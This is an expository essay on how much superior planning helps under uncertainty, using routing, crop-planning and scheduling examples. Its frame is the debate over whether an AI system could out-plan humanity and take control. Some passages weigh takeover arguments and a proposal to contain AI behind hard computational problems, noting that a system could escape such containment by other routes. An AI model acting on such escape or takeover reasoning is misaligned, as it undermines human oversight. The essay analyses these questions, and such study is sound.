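# How much a better planner gains when the world is uncertain

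## The question, and how an unknown differs from a hard calculation

Planning means choosing actions in advance, either to reach a goal or to do as well as possible by some measure. A factory manager plans which order to run first, a shopkeeper plans how much to stock, and a general plans where to send the reserves. Their plans depend on things they usually have to estimate, such as the length of a repair, next month's demand or the enemy's intentions. A planner that calculates better than its rivals gets more out of the same estimates, but this advantage shrinks as the estimates get worse, and people disagree about how fast.

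Researchers face this question in operations research, the applied mathematics of schedules, inventories and routes, whenever they compare a quick planning method with an exact one. People who think about the dangers of artificial intelligence also disagree about it. Some expect that an AI system much better at strategy than any person could outmanoeuvre humanity and take control. Others reply that strategy depends on guesses about people, markets and governments, and that calculation does not correct poor guesses.

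### Planners, plans and policies

The robotics textbook *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) defines a planner as whatever constructs a plan, machine or human. The planner starts with a description of the situation, the possible actions, some account of how each action changes the situation, and an objective, which is a criterion for telling good results from bad.

A courier has twenty parcels to deliver. The objective is to minimize driving time, the inputs are the driving times between each pair of addresses, and a plan is an order in which to visit them. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such orders, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take about 77 years to check them all. Better exact methods handle twenty stops easily, but routing is NP-hard, and no known method finds the exact best answer to an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

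So the courier may prefer a heuristic, a quick method that gives a good plan but not necessarily the best one, such as always driving to the nearest remaining address. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people do much the same when they plan a holiday or organise an event. They put in some effort and then accept a result that is good enough.

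An optimal plan is the one that scores best on a stated objective, given a stated model and inputs. If a courier plans a route using last week's driving times and a bridge closed this morning, the optimal route for those times may be slow in practice.

A fixed list of stops is the simplest kind of plan. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the planner has observed so far. In symbols, it is a function π that assigns an action u = π(x) to every situation x that might arise. *Defining a plan*, a passage from LaValle's book, explains that a policy is useful because it specifies what to do in whatever situation arises, even if nobody can predict which one will. The rule can also depend on the stage k, so that u = π(x, k). For example, the courier goes back for a missed parcel if it is noon, but leaves it until the next day if it is five o'clock.

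### A hard calculation and a missing fact

Difficulty and uncertainty are easy to confuse, since both leave a planner without an answer.

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a series of public challenges connected with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. It is the product of two large primes. Nothing about the puzzle is hidden, because the digits completely determine the answer. Yet the primes were not public until 19 September 2026, when Weis (2026) published them in *RSA-896* after finding them with the AI model Claude. Anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes the problems behind cryptography as typically hard to solve and very easy to check.

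Better methods and more machines reduce the time such a calculation takes. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-896 was the second factoring record in 16 days. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that attacks on older keys had advanced further, but that keys of 2048 bits or more were still secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated on 1 December that a 2048-bit key was about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 using the standard method for ordinary computers.

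That estimate describes one known method, and a faster one may exist. In late November, a rumour spread that an AI company had found one. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that the likely source was a set of Google papers, which contained no faster method. If the rumour had been true, better calculation alone would have been enough, because all the necessary information was available from the start.

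Suppose an intruder trying to unlock a stranger's computer finds a note in which the owner has written that the password is the name of her first cat. The best guess is easy to work out. It is the most common cat name for that country and decade. If one cat in a hundred had that name, the guess succeeds one time in a hundred, and a far more intelligent guesser who has read the same note does no better. Clues about the owner's age and language might improve the odds a little, and a clever guesser would learn more from them than a dull one. But a family chose the name on a whim decades ago, and nothing in the note indicates which name they chose.

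The intruder could get around this by asking the owner's sister, looking through old photographs, or finding a software fault that makes the password irrelevant. If the computer allows unlimited attempts, trying a list of a few thousand cat names will probably work. A good planner may be very good at choosing among these methods, but none of them involves calculating the cat's name better, and most require acting on the world, which takes time and may attract attention.

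The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) similarly separates questions that need a better idea, questions that need more computing power or equipment, and questions for which the relevant information was never recorded or no longer exists. It also describes an intermediate case, in which the planner knows the rules and the starting point but can learn the outcome only by working through every step. It adds that people often cannot tell in advance which kind of obstacle they face, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

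### Five kinds of unknown

A better planner can do more about some unknowns than others. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated "risk", which statistics can handle, from "uncertainty", which it cannot. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, illustrate risk with the odds at a roulette table and uncertainty with the likelihood of peace in the Middle East within five years, then refine the distinction into a scale of levels. To compare planners, it helps to sort unknowns into five kinds: random with known odds, random with odds the planner can learn, discoverable by spending time or resources, impossible to discover in practice, and chosen by an opponent.

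Uncertainty is mildest when the odds are known. Lo and Mueller illustrate this case with an honest casino whose rules are transparent. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so a gambler loses an average of 1/37 of each stake, or 2.7 per cent. A cleverer gambler can't improve on that calculation. More complex problems with known odds leave more to work out. Operations researchers use the term "value of the stochastic solution" for the average gain from planning for the whole range of outcomes instead of for the average one.

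Without posted odds, the gambler has to infer them from experience. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) distinguishes between whether a coin is fair, which repeated tossing reveals, and the result of the next toss, which no experiment reveals in advance. After n tosses of a coin whose true chance of heads is p, the typical error in the estimate of p is √(p(1−p)/n). For a fair coin that is 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000, so a hundred times the data makes the estimate ten times as precise, however intelligent the gambler is.

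The odds also have to stay the same in the meantime. Lo and Mueller describe a possibly dishonest casino that changes its rules from time to time without notice. Even an infinite amount of data would leave some uncertainty there, and they think economics and finance often resemble this casino more than the honest one.

Some facts already exist, and a planner can pay to discover them. Examples are a cat's name, a competitor's production costs, and the effect of a new drug, which a company learns by running a trial. The skill is in choosing which facts to pay for. The most a planner should pay is the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the planner would do, on average, by knowing every uncertain input than by following the best plan made without that knowledge.

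Other facts are out of reach in practice, such as what two people now dead said in an unrecorded conversation. The future of a chaotic system is out of reach for a different reason. Tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits even a superintelligence, which they define as a mind with arbitrarily large computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. No instrument is perfectly precise, and more thinking cannot correct the resulting errors. Their argument still allows intelligence to be useful, because the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable when its details are not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

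An opponent's choice differs from an unknown such as a storm because the opponent may be trying to guess the planner's choice at the same time, and may change course on learning the plan. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. A better planner therefore gains only against players whose choices follow a pattern.

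Where an unknown falls in this scheme depends partly on who is planning. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), following the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, counts uncertainty as "aleatory", or inherently random, when the modeller does not foresee a possibility of reducing it. The owner of the password knows her cat's name, and a shopkeeper who records every sale can learn odds that the shop next door has to guess. An AI system with more data or better instruments than people have could look up or estimate some things that people can't. This would be a real advantage in information, separate from any skill in calculating once the information is there.

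### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that superior planning would not let an AI system take over the world can be set out like this:

1. With known inputs, good heuristics already come close to the optimum.
2. With uncertain inputs, the remaining gap shrinks.
3. Strategy in human affairs has inputs at least as uncertain as a factory's.
4. A superior planner cannot remove much of that uncertainty.
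5. Small advantages do not add up to decisive ones.
6. Takeover requires a decisive advantage in planning.

The optimality gap, or "gap", is how much worse a plan scores than the best plan available to someone with the same information. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse.

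On heuristics with known inputs (premise 1), LaValle remarks that many algorithms produce solutions "not too far from optimal in practice", which reduces the motivation for seeking optimal ones. The gap from optimal varies from problem to problem, and operations researchers can measure it.

Premise 2, that uncertainty shrinks the gap, requires the gap itself to get smaller, not just harder to notice. Suppose the table gives 300 minutes for the courier's optimal route and 312 for the heuristic's. If traffic adds or removes half an hour at random, and affects both routes alike, the courier would hardly notice the difference on a given day, but the optimal route would still be 12 minutes faster on average. That advantage disappears only if the table is wrong in a way that leaves the best route on paper no better on the road.

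On human affairs (premise 3), Powell's *Modeling uncertainty* sorts the sources of uncertainty into twelve categories and finds only one of them in chess, but all twelve in complex problems such as supply chains or public health. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that long-term political forecasting offers experts almost no reliable cues to learn from. However, Kahneman and Klein put warfare alongside poker, as a field with a great deal of uncertainty where the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. The argument works only if skill is close to useless, which uncertain outcomes alone don't establish.

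Sotala also gives both sides of the dispute over whether a better planner could predict further ahead (premise 4). He quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond a certain time horizon more computing power does not help, because uncertainty dominates. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may be far from them.

Whether small advantages add up (premise 5) depends on how often the planner gets to use them. A gambler with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet is little better off than anyone else after one bet, but has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after ten thousand. Small advantages might not add up this way in contests for power if the important moments are few, or if rivals notice who is winning and join forces against the leader.

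Premise 6, the last, is that an AI system could not prevail without a decisive advantage in planning. This rules out the possibility that a system with plans no better than a competent general's might prevail through speed, numbers or control of machines that people depend on.

If all six premises held, an AI system could be the best planner in the world and still be unable to take over. The first five, which partly resemble an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, together imply that planning could not give it a decisive advantage. The sixth is that takeover would require that advantage. Without the sixth, the conclusion would be only that superior planning is not enough by itself. Even someone who gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, and thought them independent, should give only about a 53% chance that all six are true. If any premise were false, this argument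 would no longer be a reason to rule out takeover, though that would not make takeover likely.

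## How far good heuristics fall short when the inputs are known

Premise 1 is that good heuristics already come close to the optimum when the planner knows every input. Routing is a good test because it is NP-hard and researchers have measured how far heuristic routes are from the optimum.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ for n stops. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which the evidence for a "yes" can be checked fast. One such question is whether some round trip through a list of stops takes less than 300 minutes, since anyone given the route can add up its times. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

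The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of stops. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for this or any other NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

Even if no method can quickly find the shortest route on every map, one may still do so on nearly all the maps people use, or quickly find a slightly longer route on all of them. The University of Waterloo's *2,079,471 stars* quotes the popular belief that the universe will end before a computer finds the best route through 28 cities. This is about right for a computer that checks every route, but researchers with better methods have found the shortest routes through more than 100,000 points.

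### Routes within a fraction of a per cent

Some heuristics do poorly even on tiny problems. Suppose a courier has stops 1 km east, 2 km west, 5 km east and 10 km west of the depot, all on one road. Always driving to the nearest remaining stop, then returning to the depot, takes 36 km. That is 20% longer than the 30 km route that goes to the eastern end, then the western end, then back to the depot.

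In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the best one, as long as distances are the same in both directions and going via a third stop is never a shortcut. It has three steps:

1. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects all the stops. It is no longer than the best round trip, because a round trip with one link removed still connects everything.
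2. Pair up the stops that have an odd number of links, using extra links that are as short as possible in total. A round trip through only these stops contains two such pairings, made of alternate links, and the shorter one is at most half the length of the best round trip.
3. Every stop now has an even number of links, so a driver can use each link once and return to the start. Skipping stops the second time round makes the route no longer.

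The total is therefore at most one and a half times the optimum. *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2020) improved this guarantee, but by far too little to matter to a driver.

The guarantee covers the worst possible map, and heuristics usually do much better. Researchers can measure how much better without knowing the shortest tour by comparing a heuristic's tour with a lower bound. To find the bound, they give each link a number from 0 to 1, require the numbers at each stop to add up to two, and minimize the sum of each link's length times its number. Every real tour fits this rule, with 1 for the links it uses and 0 for the rest, so the minimum can't exceed the length of the shortest tour. The bound holds even though the solution may contain fractions and not describe a route anyone could drive. Adding more rules that all real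 tours obey raises the bound.

The best-known large test is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases around the world. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives the record as 7,515,755,912 metres, which Yuichi Nagata set in October 2025 by shortening the previous best tour by 44 metres. His tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one. Since June 2003, better methods and faster computers have shortened the best tour found by only about 0.036%.

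Exact solutions take far more work. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) confirmed the best solution to a problem from chip design. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* puts the original computation at about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. *3D Star TSPs*, also from Waterloo, lists an optimal tour for a larger problem, with 119,614 stars, and a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible.

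Heuristics found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea months before it was proved to be the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in heuristics for this problem, received the table of walking times in December 2024 and had a tour within an hour. It was 0.09% longer than the optimum, a difference of less than four hours in a walk of 178 days. The next day he combined 47 heuristic tours into a better one, which turned out to be optimal. Proving that no shorter tour existed took about 44 years of processor time over three months. A planner with unlimited computing power could have confirmed that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest, but could not have improved on it.

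### The claim that complexity will keep AI weak

Some writers have argued that computational complexity limits AI. Ramez Naam, in a post on why runaway growth in machine intelligence is further away than it appears, pointed out that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs, at least for now, because some of these problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers.

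More recent versions are about everyday planning. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* lists seating plans, packing and exam timetables among the problems that even a superhuman intelligence would struggle to solve exactly. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, goes further and proposes using hard problems to contain AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

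In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen set out the argument as a chain of premises and disputed nearly all of them. In short, the premises are that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, that anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small, that the best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger ones, and that doing so brings little reward, both immediately and in the long run.

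Gwern disputes the claim that most important tasks are intractable, because the proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, while people usually need good answers in typical cases. Planners routinely translate their problems into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard in general, yet Jussi Rintanen's planning program proved that one airport problem had no solution within a given number of steps, even though the SAT version had 1.12 million variables and 108 million conditions. Gwern's example of approximation is the world tour, which by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

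A planner can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person needs less skill if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. This is also a problem for Pebblebed's proposal, because a hard problem confines an AI system only if it cannot escape any other way than by solving it. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency often got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys or exploiting faulty software.

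Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of the problem and leaves out constant factors, such as differences in speed between two machines or two programs. These differences are a good objection to the claim that the best solver handles only slightly larger tasks when the problems are milder, but a weak one when the hardest problems must be solved exactly. If the running time grows as the cube of the problem's size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems ten times as large in the same time. If the time doubles with each extra stop, the same computer can handle only about ten more stops.

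Gwern also disputes that small improvements bring only small rewards. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes, even before any gains compound. In response to Naam's calculation, Gwern argues that an AI could produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by copying itself, and could also use more computers.

The everyday-problems post's author told a commenter that he mostly agreed with Gwern, and described complexity as a "soft limit" in some circumstances. Another commenter pointed out that an AI model could recognise a packing problem and hand it to specialised software.

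Gwern's reply refutes the argument that complexity limits AI in general, but its best evidence also supports premise 1. If existing software gets within 0.05% of the best tour, NP-hardness barely limits an AI system in routing, but there is also very little left for greater intelligence to improve. A better planner gains most where current methods fall far short and better ones are possible.

Chess is such a case, since both players see the whole board and people have studied the game for centuries. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Under the standard rating formula, the program's expected score against him is about 94%, with a draw counting as half a win. Komodo didn't play perfect chess either, but it used better heuristics than Carlsen. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks better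 heuristics are all that machines would need to defeat humanity. So for chess, premise 1 is false of the best human heuristics.

### When the affordable approximations are poor

Suppose an engineer wants to choose a crystal for a solar cell without making the crystal first. The crystal's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, matters because it affects which light the cell absorbs. The engineer knows which atoms the crystal contains and how they are arranged. These facts determine the band gap through the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, so only the calculation remains.

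The exact calculation is infeasible because every electron affects every other, so a computer would have to store a number for each possible combination of their positions. For N electrons on a grid with K points in each of three directions, that is K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so even a coarse grid with K = 10 would require 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

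Physicists therefore solve an easier equation, based on the electron density at each point, and approximate how the electrons affect one another. The common version that needs the least computation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. It often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, GW, models the interactions in more detail.

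The running time of LDA typically grows as N³ and that of GW as N⁴, where N now counts only the outer electrons. Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and assume for simplicity that the constant factors are equal:

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

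Both methods run in polynomial time, but a computer a thousand times faster would still need 19 years for the largest GW calculation, and the result might not be accurate. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, even the full version of GW was off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The approximation causes these errors, so a faster computer would not reduce them.

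Machine learning can greatly reduce the computing needed for such calculations. A program can learn from LDA results on small pieces of a material and predict what LDA would give for larger ones, or suggest a good starting point so that the calculation finishes sooner. Neither makes the answer more accurate than LDA. To improve accuracy, a program has to learn from measurements or more accurate calculations, or help physicists find a better approximation for the interactions. Physicists are trying this too, and an AI system much better at physics might succeed. Nobody knows how accurate a practical method could become, so the two existing methods in the table don't set a limit on future ones.

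The engineer can also change the problem by using a rough calculation to rule out most of several thousand candidate crystals, a slower one to narrow down the rest, and a laboratory to make and measure the few that remain. Experiments then replace much of the calculation, but even a brilliant planner would need time and money to run them.

### AI on problems with complete information

AI systems have recently solved long-standing problems about computation. These results show how much methods can improve, though the practical gains vary widely.

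In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) describes their method, which finds the cheapest set of links connecting a network, as in the first step of Christofides's method. It takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness. They credited the main ideas to the OpenAI model GPT-6.2 Astra. Finding a minimum spanning tree is not NP-hard, and older methods already found an exactly optimal one, including a randomised method that took linear time on average. An engineer laying cable would therefore not get a cheaper network from the new method.

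*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), written with help from the same model, gives a faster way to find shortest paths, another problem that computers could already solve exactly. In October, researchers used an idea from an Anthropic model to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in about n^2.9995 steps. Experts had long thought n³ was essentially the limit. For a network of a million points, the new method saves only 0.7% of the steps if constant factors are equal.

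The most surprising result for NP-hard problems concerned 3SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method's exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. The paper also shows that many limits derived from the hypothesis, including one for the travelling salesman problem with straight-line distances, still hold in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis.

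Nobody will use the new algorithms for planning soon. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem would have to be before Anthropic's algorithm beat the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, and with only as many conditions as variables, the problem would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or roughly 10¹²⁶.

Suppose an organiser wants to split a group into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) notes that a fast method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. Aaronson reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) and earlier posts that an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that improving on this kind of guarantee is NP-hard for many problems. If P and NP differ,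 no planner, however intelligent, can quickly guarantee better results in every case. It could still do better on most of the groups that people want to split.

Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Practical uses can come quickly when a problem requires an exact answer, as factoring does. A number close to a prime factor of an encryption key is useless to a code-breaker, so faster methods matter as soon as they make it feasible to factor a key.

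Premise 1 therefore holds for routing, spanning trees and shortest paths, where decades of work have left little room for a better plan. It fails for factoring and for predicting some properties of materials, and the chess example shows that even expert human heuristics can be far from the best available. For most plans in business, politics or war, nobody has written down a complete objective or calculated a lower bound like the one for the world tour, so nobody knows how far these plans are from the best possible.

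## How to measure what planning and information are each worth

A planner who doesn't know all the inputs can fall short by choosing badly or by not knowing enough. To tell these apart, operations researchers compare the planner's result with two others. One is the clairvoyant benchmark, the result of knowing every uncertain input in advance. The other is the result of the best policy that uses only the planner's own information.

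Let W be the average profit with foresight, R the average profit of the best policy without it, and P the average profit of the plan in use. Then

W − P = (W − R) + (R − P).

The first part, W − R, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and only better information can reduce it. The second part, R − P, is the optimality gap, and better planning can close it. Premise 2, that uncertainty shrinks the gap, concerns only R − P.

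How much of a gain is due to planning and how much to information depends on what counts as the same information. Suppose two farmers have the same weather records, and one spots a pattern that the other misses. Her extra profit comes from better planning, because the other farmer had the records too. But analysts usually take the odds as given, so they can credit to information some of the gain that a better planner could have made from the same records.

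### The formulas

The profit from decision x when the uncertain inputs turn out to be ξ is v(x, ξ), and the cost is c(x, ξ). E[ ] means the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The plan x̄ is the one that would be best if every uncertain input equaled its average.

| | When the aim is profit | When the aim is low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight (W) | E[maxₓ v(x, ξ)] | E[minₓ c(x, ξ)] |
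| Best plan without foresight (R) | maxₓ E[v(x, ξ)] | minₓ E[c(x, ξ)] |
| Plan for the average (A) | E[v(x̄, ξ)] | E[c(x̄, ξ)] |
| EVPI | W − R | R − W |
| Value of the stochastic solution (VSS) | R − A | A − R |

VSS (Birge, 1982, *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*) is therefore the optimality gap of a planner who plans for the average.

Neither quantity can be negative. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025), a paper on cargo shipping, reproduces the proof. Someone with foresight can always copy the plan of someone without it, so W is at least as good as R. The best planner could have chosen x̄, so R is at least as good as A.

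### A farmer with three crops

*The Farmers Problem* (Vatn, 2024) works through a standard textbook example. A farmer has 500 acres and must decide in spring how much wheat, corn and sugar beet to plant. His cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn, and he can sell any surplus or buy what is missing at a higher price. Beet is the most profitable crop for the first 6,000 tons, which sell for $36 a ton, but anything more sells for $10 a ton. Good weather raises all yields by 20%, bad weather lowers them by 20%, and good, normal and bad years are equally likely.

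| Plan (acres of wheat, corn, beet) | Good year | Normal year | Bad year | Average profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| For average yields (120, 80, 300) | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |
| For all three kinds of year (170, 80, 250) | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| With foresight (changes each year) | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |

VSS is $108,390 − $107,240 = $1,150, and EVPI is $115,406 − $108,390 = $7,016. Under the rule given in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970), the farmer should pay at most $7,016 a year for a perfect forecast. A farmer who plans for average yields earns, on average, $8,166 a year less than one with a perfect forecast, and better planning recovers only 14% of that difference.

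The $1,150 comes entirely from moving 50 acres from beet to wheat. In a normal year, 300 acres of beet yield exactly 6,000 tons, but in a good year they yield 7,200, and the last 1,200 tons sell at the low price. Each acre of beet beyond the 250th therefore brings in $240 in a good year, $720 in a normal year and $576 in a bad one. After $260 in planting costs, the average profit is $252. The same acre under wheat earns $275 on average, so the move gains $23 an acre, or $1,150 in total.

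The better plan looks worse in two years out of three. It also looks worse in advance, because a farmer who assumes average yields expects the other plan to earn $118,600, though its true average is $11,360 lower.

A farmer who always planted for a bad year, with 100 acres of wheat, 25 of corn and 375 of beet, would do much worse than one who planned for the average. He would make only $86,600 on average, and his optimality gap would be $21,790, about three times the EVPI. So the example shows that information matters more than planning to a farmer who already plans sensibly, but not in general.

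### What makes VSS large or small

Planning for the average can also lose money when doing nothing would break even. Suppose a shopkeeper buys goods for 1 each and sells them for 1.5. Demand is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and unsold goods are worthless. Average demand is 50, so she orders 50. Half the time she sells them all and makes 25, and half the time she sells none and loses 50, for an average loss of 12.5.

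Each item she orders costs 1 and brings in 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average, so her best plan is to order nothing and earn 0. With foresight, she would order 100 when the customers were coming and nothing otherwise, and earn 25 on average. VSS is 12.5 and EVPI is 25. Better planning raises her average result from a loss of 12.5 to 0, which closes a third of the shortfall, compared with a seventh for the farmer.

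Changing one price can reverse this result. If the goods sold for 2, every order from 0 to 100 would break even on average. Ordering the average would be as good as any other plan, so VSS would be zero, while EVPI would double to 50. Maggioni and Wallace, in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, caution that changing a single number can drastically change a problem's VSS, although people often quote VSS as if it described a whole class of problems.

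If the price stays at 1.5 but demand is easier to predict, at either 45 or 55, ordering 50 earns 21.25 on average, the best order of 45 earns 22.5, and foresight earns 25. VSS falls from 12.5 to 1.25 and EVPI from 25 to 2.5, so both are ten times larger when demand is ten times more variable. Contrary to premise 2, uncertainty gives a careful planner more of an advantage over one who ignores it. The premise could still be true of two planners who both take uncertainty into account, which researchers can test with wrong forecasts.

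VSS is zero when the result depends on the uncertain inputs in a simple enough way. For example, a courier who must choose a route in the morning and stick to it may want the lowest average driving time. A route's average time is the sum of the average times for its legs, however much the traffic varies. The route that is best for average traffic therefore has the lowest average driving time, even if knowing the day's traffic would save half an hour. Birge, in *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, proved that a simple method that ignores randomness also finds the optimal decisions in some problems with decisions over time.

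Planning for the average goes wrong when being above average and being below it have unequal consequences. The farmer's beet price drops at 6,000 tons, and the shopkeeper loses more on an unsold item than she makes on a sold one. Limits on capacity have the same effect. Suppose a van with room for ten crates collects from four customers. Three have two crates each, and the fourth has one or seven, with equal odds, which the driver discovers on arrival. The results for one set of distances are:

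- **Planning for the average of four crates:** the driver takes the shortest round trip, 10 km, but has to make an extra trip to the depot when there are seven crates, which brings the distance to 18 km. The average is 14 km.
- **Planning for both cases:** the driver goes to the uncertain customer first. The trip is 11 km with one crate and 14 km with seven, because the driver knows early enough to unload at a convenient point. The average is 12.5 km.
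- **Foresight:** the trip is 10 km or 14 km, for an average of 12 km.

Here VSS is 1.5 km and EVPI only 0.5 km, so planning accounts for three quarters of the shortfall.

In larger models, the gain from planning for every case can be a small share of the cost. *Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) models a country like India that has to choose shipping routes and fuel stocks before it knows whether straits such as Hormuz will be blocked. Planning for the whole range of disruptions was about 1.35% better than planning for the average. The planner can redirect ships after learning which straits are open, so foresight would improve only the decisions made beforehand.

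EVPI also depends on the planner's budget. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) examined how to protect hospitals from floods. Foresight would reduce the expected cost by $121.48 million with a budget of $50 million, but by only $10.31 million with a budget of $600 million. This is probably because a planner with more money can protect most hospitals whatever happens, and so has less need to guess which ones to protect. In the same study, planning for the average flood depth led to far too little investment.

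The plan for the average can still be useful when the VSS is large. Maggioni and Wallace suggest keeping that plan's choice of activities, such as which factories to open, and recalculating the amounts with the uncertainty included. For the farmer, this recovers the whole $1,150, because the plan for average yields had the right three crops but the wrong acreages.

All these figures depend on the assumed outcomes, as the lecture notes *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* point out. If the three crops' yields varied independently, with every value between 80% and 120% of normal equally likely, the farmer's best plan would be to plant about 279 acres of beet instead of 250.

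### Why nobody can follow the clairvoyant plan

Even an extremely good planner could not reach the clairvoyant benchmark by thinking harder. Rolf Möhring's slides *Scheduling policies* illustrate this with three jobs and two machines. One job takes two hours and the others take one hour each, and each job is equally likely to be the long one. The aim is to finish all three as early as possible.

The jobs look identical at the start, so the scheduler can begin with jobs 1 and 2. If one of them is the long job, the other machine is free after an hour and does job 3, so all the work is finished after two hours. If job 3 is the long one, it can't start until the end of the first hour, and the work takes three hours. The average is (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 7/3 hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes, and no policy does better.

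Someone with foresight would always start the long job immediately and finish in two hours. No policy can do this, because it would mean starting different jobs in situations that look exactly the same ("Offline optimum is not a policy", in the words of the slides). The best average a policy can achieve is 7/3 hours, so a scheduler who achieves it has an optimality gap of zero, and the extra 20 minutes are all expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

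Comparing this scheduler only with foresight could lead someone to conclude, mistakenly, that it wastes a seventh of the time. People can make the same mistake when they judge any human institution in hindsight.

### Guarantees for the worst case

EVPI is an average for one problem with known odds. Computer scientists often want a guarantee that covers every problem of a given type, including those where nobody knows the odds. An online algorithm is a method that must make decisions before it has all its input. Its competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between its result and the clairvoyant result on the same input.

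Suppose a visitor to a city can rent a bicycle for 10 a day or buy one for 100, and doesn't know how long she will stay. She can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If she leaves within nine days, she pays no more than she would have if she had known the length of her stay. If she stays longer, she pays 190 instead of 100. This strategy has a competitive ratio of 1.9, because she never pays more than 1.9 times what she would have paid with foresight.

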